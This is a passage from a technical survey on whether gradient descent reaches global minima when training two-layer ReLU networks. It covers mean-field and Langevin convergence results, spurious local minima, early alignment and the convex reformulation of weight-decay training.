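The last step needs infinite width. A finite network has only m neurons, and the cone may contain none of them. A cone with a half-angle of 30 degrees contains about one in 3,500 random directions when each neuron has ten weights, and about one in 10³¹ when each has a hundred. Chizat and Bach proved that the final objective approaches the minimum as m grows, but not how fast. Boursier and colleagues' 2ⁿ example shows that no modest width is enough for all data when training includes weight decay.

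Chizat and Bach also had to assume that μ converges, because they could not rule out flows that never do. They do not expect such flows when the weights stay bounded. But with the logistic loss and no weight decay, the loss has no global minimum if the network can classify every training example correctly, so the flow cannot converge and the theorem does not apply. A further condition excludes surfaces h so irregular that no suitable cone boundary exists. They regard this condition as purely technical, though hard to check.

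The kink in the ReLU makes the gradient flow of the ordinary weights ill-defined, so Chizat and Bach changed the parameters. Each neuron has a fixed output sign and effective input weights θ_i|θ_i|, where training adjusts the θ_i. The network can represent the same functions, but the penalty Σ θ_i² is now the sum of the absolute values of the effective input weights, whereas weight decay on an ordinary ReLU network amounts to penalising their Euclidean length. The ReLU theorem therefore applies to an objective that is similar to the usual regularised one but not identical.

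Chizat and Bach used SGD without a penalty to train ordinary ReLU networks on targets produced by a network of four neurons with two input weights each. Training failed with 5 neurons and succeeded with 10 and with 100. On several synthetic problems, training succeeded with slightly more neurons than the target contained. Training only the output weights of neurons fixed on a grid is a convex problem, but it required a number of neurons that grows exponentially with the dimension.

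### Activations other than ReLU

Many networks use smooth activations such as GELU and SiLU, which look like a ReLU with a rounded corner and are not homogeneous. Petit, Poon and Peyré extended the theorem to these activations in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026), for the training loss without weight decay.

Their proof relies on the network being linear in the output weights. Without weight decay, h(u, α) = αg(u) for some function g, whatever the activation. Since α′ = −g(u) under gradient flow,

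(α²)′ = 2αα′ = −2h.

If h stays below −η along a neuron's path, α² grows by at least 2ηt in time t. If a positive share of neurons follow such paths, this again contradicts convergence. Petit and colleagues use the term "escape region" for a set of starting points from which h stays negative. The hard part is to show that an escape region exists around every distribution that is not a global minimum, and they do this differently for different activations.

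GELU and SiLU look like ReLU when the weights are large, so a version of the cone argument works far from the origin. The argument also covers Mish, ELU, softplus and logsigmoid. For bounded activations such as sigmoid and tanh, the escape region consists of neurons with a large output weight and with g(u) at most −η. But the slope of g shrinks as the input weights grow. Chizat and Bach's 2018 proof for bounded activations used a fixed lower bound on this slope, which may not hold. Petit and colleagues corrected the proof by bounding the slope multiplied by |u|, which required an extra assumption.

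Both constructions require the inputs to have a continuous probability density, so they do not apply to a finite training set. A third construction allows finite data and networks with several outputs, for most of the same activations. It uses a thin tube of neurons around a point where |g|² has a local maximum that curves downward in every direction. Petit and colleagues assume that such a point exists for every distribution that is not a global minimum. This assumption cannot hold if there are no more examples than input dimensions, because some changes to a neuron's input weights then do not affect its output on any example, so the maximum is flat in those directions.

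The 2026 theorem also allows starting weights drawn from a bell curve, whereas Chizat and Bach required them to be bounded. The same method works for a single attention layer, the main building block of transformers, with infinitely many attention heads. Petit and colleagues still assume convergence, and their activations must have a continuous derivative, which excludes ReLU.

### Adding noise

Random noise makes it possible to prove convergence instead of assuming it. Chizat (2022), in *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, studied gradient descent in which every weight also takes a random step of variance 2ητ at each update, where η is the step size and τ, the temperature, sets the amount of noise. With infinitely many neurons and tiny steps, this training minimises a different objective:

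F_τ(μ) = F(μ) + τ ∫ μ log μ.

Here F is the original objective, including any weight decay, and the integral is the negative entropy of μ, which is low when the neurons are spread out. F_τ has exactly one minimum. Chizat proved that the gap between F_τ and its minimum shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2τρt), where ρ is the constant in a log-Sobolev inequality. This inequality has the same role here as the PL condition has for ordinary weights. The neurons don't have to start spread out, because the noise spreads them.

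The 2022 paper *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics* derives convergence rates for both continuous time and discrete steps. It shows that the log-Sobolev inequality holds with weight decay if the neurons' outputs and the slope of the loss are bounded. But the log-Sobolev constant ρ can be tiny. If the part of h that comes from the training loss always lies between −B and B, the standard criteria that Chizat lists give ρ ≥ (β/τ)e^(−2B/τ), so the guaranteed rate is 2βe^(−2B/τ). With β = 0.01 and B = 1, the bound on the time to halve the gap is about 260 units at τ = 1 and 17 billion at τ = 0.1.

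A high temperature makes training converge quickly but moves the minimum. If the data had no effect, weight decay alone would set every weight to zero, but the minimum of F_τ would give each weight a Gaussian distribution with variance τ/β. With β = 0.01 and τ = 0.001, the standard deviation is 0.32, so even useless neurons keep sizeable weights.

Chizat showed that slowly removing the noise recovers the original minimum. The temperature must fall like a/log t for a large enough constant a. In the bounded example above, a must exceed 2B, so with B = 1 the temperature reaches 0.1 only after more than 480 million units of time.

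These rates are for infinite width, but noisy networks of finite width behave similarly under suitable conditions. *Uniform-in-N log-Sobolev inequality for the mean-field Langevin dynamics with convex energy* (2024) proves an inequality whose constant does not worsen as the number of neurons grows, and it applies to certain ReLU networks. *Sharp propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics, control, and games* (2026) shows that the discrepancy between any k of a network's m noisy neurons and k independent draws from the infinite-width distribution is of order k²/m², but only if the neurons interact weakly. The paper leaves objectives that are convex only under mixing, the case relevant to neural networks, for future work.

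### Finite networks without noise

The existing proofs for finite width and no noise rely on strong assumptions about the data. *Early Stage Convergence and Global Convergence of Training Mildly Parameterized Neural Networks* (Wang and Ma, 2022) covers classification with two well-separated classes. The other two proofs assume that a small ReLU network generates the targets, and the trained network has to recover its neurons. *How Gradient Descent Balances Features* (Zhu, Liu and Cevher, 2025) analyses gradient descent without weight decay. *How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features* (Zhou and Ge, 2024) proves convergence near the minimum of the regularised objective. The table lists the conditions for each proof.

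| Proof | Width | Data | Starting weights | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Ma | of order log(n/δ) | n examples in two well-separated classes | small and random | exponential or logistic loss, no weight decay |
| Zhu and colleagues | any constant m ≥ k | Gaussian inputs, k orthogonal target neurons of equal length | tiny, each neuron already leaning towards one target neuron | expected squared error, no weight decay |
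| Zhou and Ge | a constant that grows exponentially with the dimension r spanned by the target neurons | Gaussian inputs, a few target neurons with distinct directions | random, then one gradient step and a convex fit | expected squared error, with weight decay that shrinks to zero |

Only Wang and Ma's proof concerns a finite training set. They require inputs of the same class to have nonnegative inner products and inputs of different classes to have nonpositive ones. A linear classifier can separate the classes in such data, because with labels y_i = ±1, the vector v = Σ_j y_j x_j satisfies y_i v·x_i ≥ |x_i|² for every example. Wang and Ma note that images, whose pixels are nonnegative, meet this condition if we replace x by −x throughout the second class, but doing so requires knowing the labels.

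The small starting weights put the network close to the saddle point at zero. Wang and Ma showed that the neurons quickly turn towards useful directions and then keep growing. If the step size increases as the loss falls, the loss tends to zero at any chosen polynomial rate, or exponentially fast if only the input weights train. For n = 1,000 and a failure probability of 1%, the rate in their theorem is positive only above about 590 neurons. For squared error, they proved a large drop in the first steps but not convergence to zero.

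Zhu and colleagues fixed all the output weights at 1 and trained the input weights. The trained network has at least as many neurons as the target, so the minimum loss is zero. Each neuron first turns towards its nearest target neuron while remaining tiny. The neurons then grow until those grouped around each target neuron nearly add up to it. In the last phase, the loss after T further steps is at most a constant times 1/T³, which is much slower than the exponential decay in the kernel regime. Zhou and Ge point to a possible reason. Safran and co-authors showed in 2021 that the PL condition fails even close to the global minima when the target neurons are orthogonal and the trained network is wider than the target.

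The most restrictive assumption in this proof is what Zhu and colleagues call weak recovery. At the start, each neuron must lean clearly towards one target neuron and be nearly at right angles to all the others. Ordinary random weights do not satisfy this, because in 1,000 dimensions a random vector typically lies within a few degrees of a right angle to every target neuron. Zhu and colleagues describe analysing the whole of training as an open problem. The starting weights and step size must also be smaller than some polynomial in m^(−k²), where m^(−k²) is 10⁻⁹ for m = 10 neurons and k = 3 target neurons. The number of steps is therefore polynomial only if m and k stay fixed.

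Zhou and Ge allow target neurons with positive and negative output weights, at any distinct angles, as long as they span only a few dimensions and satisfy a non-degeneracy condition. Training begins with one large gradient step, which turns the neurons towards the subspace that the target neurons span. A convex program then fits the output weights. Finally, gradient descent trains both layers, and the weight decay halves each time training converges.

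The guarantee for the last stage is local. Zhou and Ge proved that gradient descent keeps making progress towards the minimum if the regularised objective starts within a constant times λ^(9/5) of the lowest value that a network of any width can reach, where λ is the strength of the weight decay. Weight decay helps because it prevents two neurons with similar directions and opposite output signs from growing while they cancel each other. In the end, every neuron either points in the direction of a target neuron or vanishes. *Optimization Dynamics in Mildly Overparametrized Models* (Zhou, 2024) pairs this theorem with a similar local one that needs no weight decay, for networks whose output weights are all positive, so that neurons cannot cancel.

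The last stage needs only as many neurons as the target has, but the step size must be at most a constant times λ¹²/d³. For λ = 0.1 and 100 input dimensions, that is 10⁻¹⁸ times the constant. The larger width in the table ensures that, after the first step, every target neuron has a trained neuron pointing in nearly the same direction. The convex program replaces the middle of training. Zhou and Ge say that proving convergence there with both layers training together is still an open problem.

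### Arbitrary data

No theorem shows that gradient descent reaches a global minimum when the neurons move far from their ordinary random starting weights, both layers train, the width is moderate and the training set is arbitrary. Petit and colleagues write that a general theory of this kind "remains elusive".

With weight decay, such a theorem would have to exclude some data, because of Boursier and colleagues' example. Without weight decay, the kernel-regime proofs show that zero loss is reachable for almost any data, but they require widths large enough to keep the neurons nearly still. At smaller widths, spurious local minima are known to occur, and Petit and colleagues point out that they occur even when the inputs are Gaussian and a two-layer ReLU network produced the targets.

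Wang's 2026 theorem on reaching the neighbourhood of a stationary point comes closest to covering arbitrary data. Wang also proved that every exact stationary point outside an exceptional set of weights is a global minimum of the training loss. Together, the two results do not prove convergence to a global minimum, because being near a stationary point does not guarantee a low loss, and that stationary point may lie in the exceptional set.

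## When does gradient descent stop at a bad local minimum?

Gradient descent can stop at a bad local minimum when too few neurons start in a useful position, when small starting weights let the neurons gather in a few directions before the network has fitted any of the data, or when several neurons settle where they compensate for one that points the wrong way. Spurious local minima exist for almost every data set, so the practical question is how often training ends at one.

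### Neurons that start off or with the wrong sign

In the one-example problem from the first section, a neuron whose two weights start equal in size can fit the example only if both start positive. If the signs are random, this happens one time in four. Now suppose the network has m such neurons, all with small starting weights.

A neuron with the wrong output sign cannot recover if |α_j| starts at least as large as |u_j|. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, use the fact that without weight decay α_j² − |u_j|² keeps its starting value throughout gradient flow. This means α_j cannot pass through zero, so its sign is fixed. Weight decay shrinks the difference α_j² − |u_j|² but does not make it negative.

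All m neurons therefore fail with probability (3/4)^m. This is about 10% for 8 neurons, 1.3% for 15 and less than one in a million for 50. The probability is the same without weight decay and with β = 1.

With n orthogonal inputs and m neurons, each example has a (3/4)^m chance of having no suitable neuron, as in Dana and colleagues' proof, so the expected number of such examples is n(3/4)^m. For n = 1,000, this is about 13 examples with 15 neurons and 0.0006 with 50.

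A neuron that is off for every training example stays off. Random batches do not help, because the neuron's gradient is zero on each example. Weight decay does not help either, because it shortens the neuron's weight vector without turning it.

### Neurons that line up too early

Inputs that are not orthogonal can switch neurons on and off during training, which sometimes rescues a neuron and sometimes makes matters worse. The clearest case is training from small weights. At the start the network outputs almost nothing, so the error on each example is just its target. With summed squared error, neuron j then follows

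u_j′ = α_j D(u_j) and α_j′ = u_j·D(u_j), where D(u) = 2 Σ_k y_k x_k

and the sum runs over the examples for which the neuron is on. Each neuron moves as if the others did not exist.

The neurons turn much faster than they grow. A neuron's turning speed does not depend on its size, but a balanced neuron that grows like e^(|D|t) needs about 14/|D| units of time to get from 10⁻⁶ to 1, and its direction settles long before then. Boursier and Flammarion call this early alignment and give explicit bounds for it. If the scale λ of the starting weights is small enough for the data, almost all neurons line up within a time proportional to log(1/λ), while their output weights change by at most a factor of λ^(−2ε) for a chosen ε below 1/3. With λ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.1, this factor is only about 16.

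Each of these neurons ends up either off for every example or close to one of a few directions. These directions are the local maxima of u·D(u) on the unit sphere for neurons with positive output weights, and the local minima for neurons with negative ones. Each activation pattern contains at most one such direction, and there are usually far fewer directions than patterns. Most data sets for which researchers have worked out the whole course of training have only one or two such directions.

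Three training examples are enough to show how gradient descent reaches a bad local minimum. Let the inputs be (−1, 2), (0, 2) and (1, 2), with targets 1, 0 and 1. Two neurons fit them exactly, with input weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and both output weights equal to 1. Now start m neurons with tiny balanced weights. At first, only the first and third examples have much effect on the weights, because the second target is 0. A neuron with a positive output weight that is active for one of these two examples turns towards that input. The two inputs have a positive inner product, so the neuron soon becomes active for the other one too. It ends up pointing close to (0, 1) and is active for all three examples. A neuron with a negative output weight turns the opposite way until it is inactive for all three. If the initial directions are random, about 35% of neurons are inactive for all three examples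 from the start and stay that way.

By the time the outputs are large enough to change the errors noticeably, every neuron is on for all the examples or for none, so the network is a linear function of its input on the training data. Gradient flow finds the best linear fit, which predicts 2/3 for every example and has a loss of 2/3. The errors are then 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3, and their contributions to the gradient cancel for a neuron that is on for all three examples. Adding neurons does not help if the starting weights are small enough, because the new neurons also end up on for all the examples or for none. Weight decay does not help either. With β = 0.1, gradient flow follows the same path and ends at a regularised objective of 0.70, whereas the two-neuron fit has an objective of 0.20.

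Boursier and Flammarion proved that on one simple data set, gradient flow from small weights converges to a stationary point that is not a global minimum, even with infinitely many neurons and unlimited training time. This is consistent with Chizat and Bach's theorem, which covers ReLU networks only after a change of parameters. That theorem's proof requires gradient flow to deform a surface of neurons continuously, and with ordinary ReLU weights the kink can break that continuity. In the three-example problem, a neuron that starts just inside the region where it is off for every example never moves, while a neighbour just outside it, with a positive output weight, turns towards (0, 1). This opens a gap between them that includes directions such as (1, 0), where a better fit needs neurons.

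More training data can make early alignment more harmful. As the number of examples grows, D(u) approaches its average over the data distribution, which for simple targets leaves only a few directions that neurons can align with. Under a restricted model of the data, *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* proves that with at least of order d³ log d examples, gradient flow from small weights ends close to the ordinary least-squares fit, whatever the width. For d = 5, d³ log d is about 200, so the five-dimensional run with 8,000 examples, whose loss levelled off at about 0.082, was probably well past this threshold, though the theorem's constant is unknown.

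The size of the starting weights determines which theorem applies. Du and colleagues' proof guarantees zero loss on the three examples above if the network is wide enough and its starting weights are large, because the neurons barely turn during training. If the weights start small, the same network can stop at a loss of 2/3 on the same data.

### Learning a network of k neurons

Bad local minima also occur with unlimited data and a target that the network is known to be able to fit perfectly. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) train one network to match another. The target network is the sum of k ReLU neurons with orthogonal unit weight vectors, and the inputs are Gaussian. The trained network has m neurons with every output weight fixed at 1, and the loss is half the expected squared difference between the two networks, without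 weight decay. If m is at least k, the global minimum is zero. Since all the output weights are positive and the loss averages over all inputs, no neuron can have the wrong output sign or be inactive on all the data.

Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each pair of sizes with m up to 20. The table gives the share of runs that ended at a spurious local minimum.

| Target neurons k | m = k | m = k + 1 | m = k + 2 |
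|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none found | none found |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | none found |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none found |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% | none found |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none found |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none found |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% | not run |

At k = m = 20 the share reached 94%. For k below 6, every run seemed to reach the global minimum.

A run that appears to have stopped might only be moving very slowly, so Safran and Shamir proved with a computer that the minima are real. Suppose that at the final point the gradient has length at most g, the curvature is at least c in every direction, and the third derivatives are at most B. Moving a distance t in any direction then changes the loss by at least

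−gt + ct²/2 − Bt³/6.

If g is tiny, this is positive at a distance slightly greater than 2g/c. The loss is therefore higher everywhere on a small sphere around the final point than at the point itself, so there must be a local minimum inside the sphere. They checked these bounds with exact arithmetic to rule out rounding errors, then showed that the loss at the minimum cannot be zero. This proves that spurious local minima exist for every k = m from 6 to 20, and for eleven of the cases with one extra neuron. The result also holds in any higher input dimension and, if the dimension is high enough, for nearly all randomly drawn target networks.

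At the bad local minimum for k = 6, five of the trained neurons each nearly match one target neuron, with a component of 0.99 along it. The sixth points away from the remaining target, with a component of −0.60. The other five compensate with components of 0.31 each along that target, so the six components add up to 0.94, close to the correct total of 1. The loss is 0.025, about a tenth of the 0.27 left by the best linear function plus a constant. Training cannot reduce it further because, with the other five neurons in these positions, any small turn of the sixth raises the loss.

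### How extra neurons remove these minima

*The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) explains why one more neuron helps so much. Splitting a neuron with weights w into two neurons with weights w/2 leaves the output unchanged and the network still at a stationary point. If the halves then move in opposite directions, to w/2 + δ and w/2 − δ, the output stays the same for any input where both are on or both are off. Where only one is on, the output rises, because max(a, 0) + max(b, 0) is greater than max(a + b, 0) when a and b have opposite signs. Such inputs lie close to the boundary where the original neuron switched on. If the network's output there is too low on balance, the loss falls, and the former minimum becomes a saddle point.

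Safran and colleagues proved that at least one neuron at a bad local minimum can be split to create a path to lower loss if the lengths of the trained weight vectors add up to at most k. They did not prove that every minimum meets this condition, but every one they found did. They ran gradient descent 500 times for each k from 6 to 100, plus 100 runs with very large starting weights. At every minimum they found, splitting any neuron would have created a path to lower loss.

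This argument covers only the old minima, and the wider network can have new ones. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Arjevani and Field, 2022) sorts the minima of the same problem by symmetry, meaning which neurons can be swapped, together with their targets, without changing the weights. One extra neuron removes the family in which all the neurons play the same role. The family in which one neuron differs from the rest, as in the six-neuron case above, exists from k = 6 on when m = k. With one extra neuron it exists from k = 8 on, and two extra neurons remove it. These thresholds match the smallest cases that Safran and Shamir found by running gradient descent. Removing less symmetric minima takes more extra neurons, so two extra neurons, which worked up to m = 20, may not be enough for much larger targets.

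Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, counted these families directly. When the inputs are Gaussian, the loss depends only on the inner products between weight vectors, so they could follow training through a small set of equations for those inner products and repeat it from 10,000 starts. The final losses fell into narrow bands, one for each number of neurons pointing away from their targets. For k = 17, the runs ended as follows:

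| Neurons pointing the wrong way | m = 17 | m = 18 | m = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

One extra neuron removed the mildest failures, but runs with three or four wrong neurons were still common. With two extra neurons, about 4 runs in 1,000 still got stuck, though the exact rate is uncertain. Safran and Shamir had found no bad local minima in 1,000 runs at this size, so such minima seem to be rare rather than absent. In a separate comparison of training methods, Huang and colleagues report that gradient descent reached the global minimum in only 77.50% of runs with two extra neurons, and in 99.48% when the output weights were also trained.

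They also added random noise to the weights at a spurious minimum and let training continue. At equal width the network returned to the minimum, but with an extra neuron it moved away.

In *Mean-Field Analysis of Loss Landscapes in Overparameterized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Huang (2026) searched for low-loss paths between minima. The method places a chain of intermediate networks between two fixed minima and moves the chain downhill in loss to trace such a path. At equal width, the paths between two copies of the same minimum, which differ only in the order of their neurons, crossed clear barriers. With one extra neuron, several chains moved into the global minimum instead, which suggests that the remaining bad minima have very narrow basins. Huang treats this as exploratory because the chains were sensitive to numerical precision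 and to the number of intermediate networks.

### Bad minima for almost every data set

Outside this Gaussian setting, spurious local minima are nearly unavoidable. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) proved in *Small Nonlinearities in Activation Functions Create Bad Local Minima in Neural Networks* that a two-layer ReLU network with squared error has infinitely many spurious local minima if the network has at least two neurons, the data points are distinct and no linear function plus a constant fits the data exactly. Their networks have bias terms, adjustable constants added to each neuron's input and to the output.

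The construction uses the mechanism from the three-example problem. Yun and colleagues choose biases large enough to switch every neuron on for every example, and set the weights so that the network computes the best linear fit. A small change to the weights leaves all the neurons on, so the network stays linear on the examples and cannot fit them better. Most of the proof shows that weights with a lower loss exist elsewhere. The theorem also covers leaky ReLU, even if its two slopes are almost equal.

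Later theorems by several groups extended this to deeper networks and other losses and activations. Christof and Kowalczyk (2022), in *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima*, removed most of the remaining restrictions. Their result applies to networks of any depth with at least two neurons in each hidden layer, to every differentiable loss whose derivative vanishes only at a perfect fit, and to every continuous activation that has a straight segment but is not a polynomial. The target can be anything except a linear function plus a constant. They used the universal approximation theorem, which shows that wide enough networks can approximate any continuous function, to prove that better weights exist without constructing them by hand.

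These minima form large sets. A two-layer network with 10 inputs and 100 neurons has 1,201 parameters, and Christof and Kowalczyk's theorem gives a set of spurious minima with at least 1,190 dimensions. For activations with a constant segment, such as ReLU, a second theorem gives a set with at least 1,200 dimensions, where the network outputs the constant with the lowest loss. Such minima arise if every neuron in a layer is off for all the data, because then only the final bias affects the loss, and the other 1,200 parameters can vary within some range without changing it.

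Neither theorem establishes how often gradient descent ends at these points. At an ordinary random start, hardly any neuron is on for all of a large and varied data set, or off for all of it. The kernel-regime proofs show that very wide networks with large starting weights reach zero loss almost every time. Early alignment matters because it can move a network into the region where these minima lie, even if the network starts outside it.

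### Level ways out that gradient descent does not take

Venturi and colleagues proved that a two-layer network without weight decay has no spurious valleys if it has at least as many neurons as training examples. Yun and colleagues' theorem that bad local minima exist also applies at these widths. The two results are compatible because the bad minima are flat. Some neighbouring points have the same loss, and a path can leave the minimum through them without increasing the loss.

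The three-example problem has such a path for a network of three neurons. Suppose that one neuron produces the whole linear fit and the other two are off for all three examples. First, the output weights of the two idle neurons move to zero, which doesn't change the loss because those neurons are off. Then their input weights move to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which doesn't change the loss because their output weights are zero. Finally, all three output weights move in a straight line to the values that fit the data exactly, so the first neuron's output weight shrinks to zero as the other two grow. After a fraction s of this last move, the loss is (2/3)(1 − s)², which falls steadily to zero.

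The same steps work in general if m is at least n and no two inputs are parallel. Each neuron's outputs on the n examples form a vector. If these vectors span all n dimensions, some choice of output weights fits the data, and because the loss is convex in the output weights, it never increases along a straight line from the current weights to that choice. If they don't span all n dimensions, some of the vectors are redundant, and we can shift output weight among the neurons without changing the network's outputs until a redundant neuron has output weight zero. We can then turn that neuron, still without changing the outputs, to a direction that adds a new dimension. Repeating this at most n times gives vectors that span all n dimensions.

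As in the two-neuron example of the first section, gradient descent does not take this path, because the gradient is zero at the start of the path. Only noise added directly to the weights, as in the Langevin methods of the previous section, would turn an idle neuron to (1, 0) by chance. For 1,000 examples, 1,000 neurons are enough to rule out spurious valleys, but Nguyen's proof that gradient descent reaches zero loss in a two-layer ReLU network from a commonly used random initialization needs about a million.

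The valley result also does not apply to Safran and Shamir's problem, where the loss is an average over infinitely many inputs, so no finite width is as large as the number of examples. Their minima curve upwards in every direction, so no level path leads out of them and each lies in a spurious valley. With weight decay, the steps above are no longer level, because the penalty changes as the weights move. The corresponding results for that case come from the convex reformulation.

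## How does a convex program find the best two-layer network?

The best two-layer ReLU network under weight decay is a sum of linear functions, each applied to only some of the training examples, and a convex program can compute all of them at once. Pilanci and Ergen (2020) proved in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* that the program's minimum value equals the global minimum of the regularised objective if the network has enough neurons. The program's solution also gives the weights of a network that reaches this minimum.

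Let X be the matrix whose n rows are the training inputs, so that Xu lists the n numbers x_k·u, and let (Xu)_+ be the same list with negative entries set to zero. If y lists the targets, the regularised objective is

½|Σ_j α_j (Xu_j)_+ − y|² + (β/2) Σ_j (|u_j|² + α_j²).

The factor ½ in front of the squared error is the convention in this literature. The first section's example did not have it.

### From squared weights to lengths

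As explained in the first section, multiplying a neuron's input weights u_j by a positive constant and dividing its output weight α_j by the same constant leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Among these rescalings, the weight-decay penalty is lowest when |u_j| = |α_j|, where ½(|u_j|² + α_j²) equals |α_j||u_j|. Replacing the penalty with β Σ_j |α_j||u_j| therefore does not change the minimum.

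The number |α_j||u_j| is the length of the vector |α_j|u_j, which together with the sign of α_j determines the neuron's contribution to the outputs. Weight decay on both layers therefore amounts to a penalty on the unsquared lengths of these vectors. A squared penalty is almost zero for a tiny vector, so it shrinks vectors without removing them. A penalty on length adds β per unit of length however short the vector is, so it removes any neuron that reduces the training loss by less than β per unit of length.

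### One linear function per activation pattern

A neuron's output is not linear in u because of the ReLU, but it becomes linear once we fix the activation pattern. Number the possible patterns from 1 to P, and let D_i be the matrix with pattern i on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by D_i keeps the entries of the examples for which the neuron is on and sets the others to zero, so a neuron with this pattern satisfies

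(Xu)_+ = D_iXu.

A vector u has pattern i if x_k·u ≥ 0 for the examples that are on and x_k·u ≤ 0 for the others. We can write all n conditions together as

(2D_i − I)Xu ≥ 0,

because the diagonal entries of 2D_i − I are +1 for examples that are on and −1 for examples that are off. A vector with x_k·u = 0 for some example fits two patterns, which does no harm because the output on that example is zero either way. The vectors that satisfy these inequalities form a convex cone. Adding two of them, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another.

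The number of possible on-off patterns depends on how the inputs are arranged. *The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks* (Ergen and Pilanci, 2023) illustrates this with the inputs (2,2), (3,3) and (1,0). Three inputs could have up to eight patterns, but only four are possible here, because the first two inputs point in the same direction and a neuron without a bias must be on for both or off for both.

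If two neurons have the same pattern and output sign, we can replace them with one neuron whose combined vector is the sum of theirs. The sum lies in the same cone, so the outputs stay the same. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so the penalty does not rise. So there is a best network with at most one neuron for each pattern and output sign, or at most 2P neurons in total.

Merging removes most of the combinatorial search. According to Pilanci and Ergen, the best exact method known before 2020 tried every combination of patterns and output signs across all m neurons. With six patterns, two output signs and five neurons, there are up to 12⁵ = 248,832 combinations. After merging, there are 12 vectors to find.

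### The program and the way back to a network

Let v_i be the combined vector of the neuron with pattern i and a positive output weight, and w_i the combined vector of the one with a negative output weight. The convex reformulation is

minimise ½|Σ_i D_iX(v_i − w_i) − y|² + β Σ_i (|v_i| + |w_i|)

subject to (2D_i − I)Xv_i ≥ 0 and (2D_i − I)Xw_i ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, P.

The first term is the squared error of a linear model, lengths are convex functions, and the constraints are linear inequalities, so the problem is convex. Without the constraints, it would be a group lasso, a regression method that penalises the lengths of groups of coefficients and so sets whole groups to zero. Here each group, or block, is one possible neuron.

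Each non-zero block of a solution gives one neuron:

- for v_i, input weights v_i/√|v_i| and output weight √|v_i|;
- for w_i, input weights w_i/√|w_i| and output weight −√|w_i|.

The two layers are then balanced, so the neuron's weight-decay penalty equals β times the length of the block. The cone constraint ensures that the neuron has pattern i, so its outputs match those in the program.

The two minima are equal because we can convert between networks and vectors that satisfy the constraints without raising the value. Rescaling and merging neurons turns any network, whatever its width, into such vectors. The map above turns any such vectors into a network with the same value, as long as the network has a neuron for each non-zero block. This proof follows Mishkin and colleagues, whereas Pilanci and Ergen's original proof uses duality. Wang and colleagues also proved that the program's solutions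 give every best network, up to reordering neurons and splitting one neuron into several that point the same way.

We can check this on the one-neuron example. With x = 1, y = 1, β = 1 and the squared error without the factor ½, the convex program minimises (1 − v + w)² + v + w over v, w ≥ 0. The solution is v = ½ and w = 0, with a value of 0.75. The map gives u = α = 1/√2, the same minimum that we found directly.

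The derivation depends little on squared error or the usual form of weight decay. Pilanci and Ergen extend it to every convex loss. Ergen and Pilanci extend it to leaky ReLU and absolute value activations, and they handle bias terms by adding a column of ones to X. They also allow other measures of the size of the input weights. If the penalty uses the sum of absolute values, the program keeps the same form, with that sum replacing each length. Chizat and Bach's mean-field theorem for ReLU networks concerns this kind of penalty, so the minimum that their flow approaches also has a convex reformulation.

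### How many neurons the minimum needs

The critical width m* is the smallest number of non-zero blocks in any optimal solution of the program. A network can attain the convex optimum if and only if it has at least m* neurons.

The two examples from the first section, x = 1 with y = 1 and x = −1 with y = 2, have a critical width of m* = 2. With β = 0.1, the program's solution has one block of length 0.9 for the first example and one of length 1.9 for the second, and its optimal value is 0.29. A network with one neuron can fit only one of the examples and reaches 0.695 at best. If gradient descent on that network ends at 0.695, it has found the network's global minimum, and the whole difference from 0.29 is due to the width. A comparison with the convex optimum therefore tests gradient descent only if the network has at least m* neurons.

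The critical width is at most n + 1, however many patterns there are. To see why, take any best network and let R = Σ_j |α_j||u_j| be its total length. Its outputs on the training examples are

Σ_j (|α_j||u_j|/R) p_j, where p_j = ±R (Xu_j/|u_j|)_+

and the sign is that of α_j. The fractions |α_j||u_j|/R add up to 1, so the outputs are a weighted average of the points p_j in n-dimensional space. Carathéodory's theorem states that a weighted average of any number of points in n dimensions is also a weighted average of at most n + 1 of them. In the plane, for example, every point of a polygon lies in a triangle formed by three of its corners. At most n + 1 of the neurons, with new lengths that still add up to R, therefore give the same outputs at the same penalty.

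A slightly different argument lowers the bound to n, and Mishkin and Pilanci (2023) turn this argument into a pruning procedure in *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks*. Each non-zero block contributes a list of n outputs. If there are more than n such blocks, their lists are linearly dependent, so some numbers c_i, not all zero, make the sum of c_i times list i equal to zero. Multiplying each block by 1 + tc_i then leaves the network's outputs unchanged for every t. While all the factors are positive, the penalty is linear in t, and its slope must be zero because otherwise some small change in t would improve on the optimum. We can therefore move t until one factor reaches zero, which removes a block without changing the objective. Repeating this leaves at most n blocks.

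Mishkin and Pilanci also proved that no further block can be dropped in this way exactly when the remaining lists are linearly independent. The program can have many solutions with different neurons, but with squared error they all give the same outputs on the training examples.

### The dual problem

The convex program produces good networks, and its dual produces lower bounds that no network can beat. Let ŷ be the network's outputs on the training examples and z any list of n numbers. Since |y − ŷ − z|² cannot be negative,

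½|y − ŷ|² ≥ z·(y − ŷ) − ½|z|².

The network's outputs are ŷ = Σ_j α_j (Xu_j)_+, so its regularised objective is at least

z·y − ½|z|² + Σ_j (β|α_j||u_j| − α_j z·(Xu_j)_+).

If |z·(Xu)_+| ≤ β for every u of length 1, no term in the sum is negative, and z·y − ½|z|² is a lower bound for every network of every width. The dual problem is to find the best such bound:

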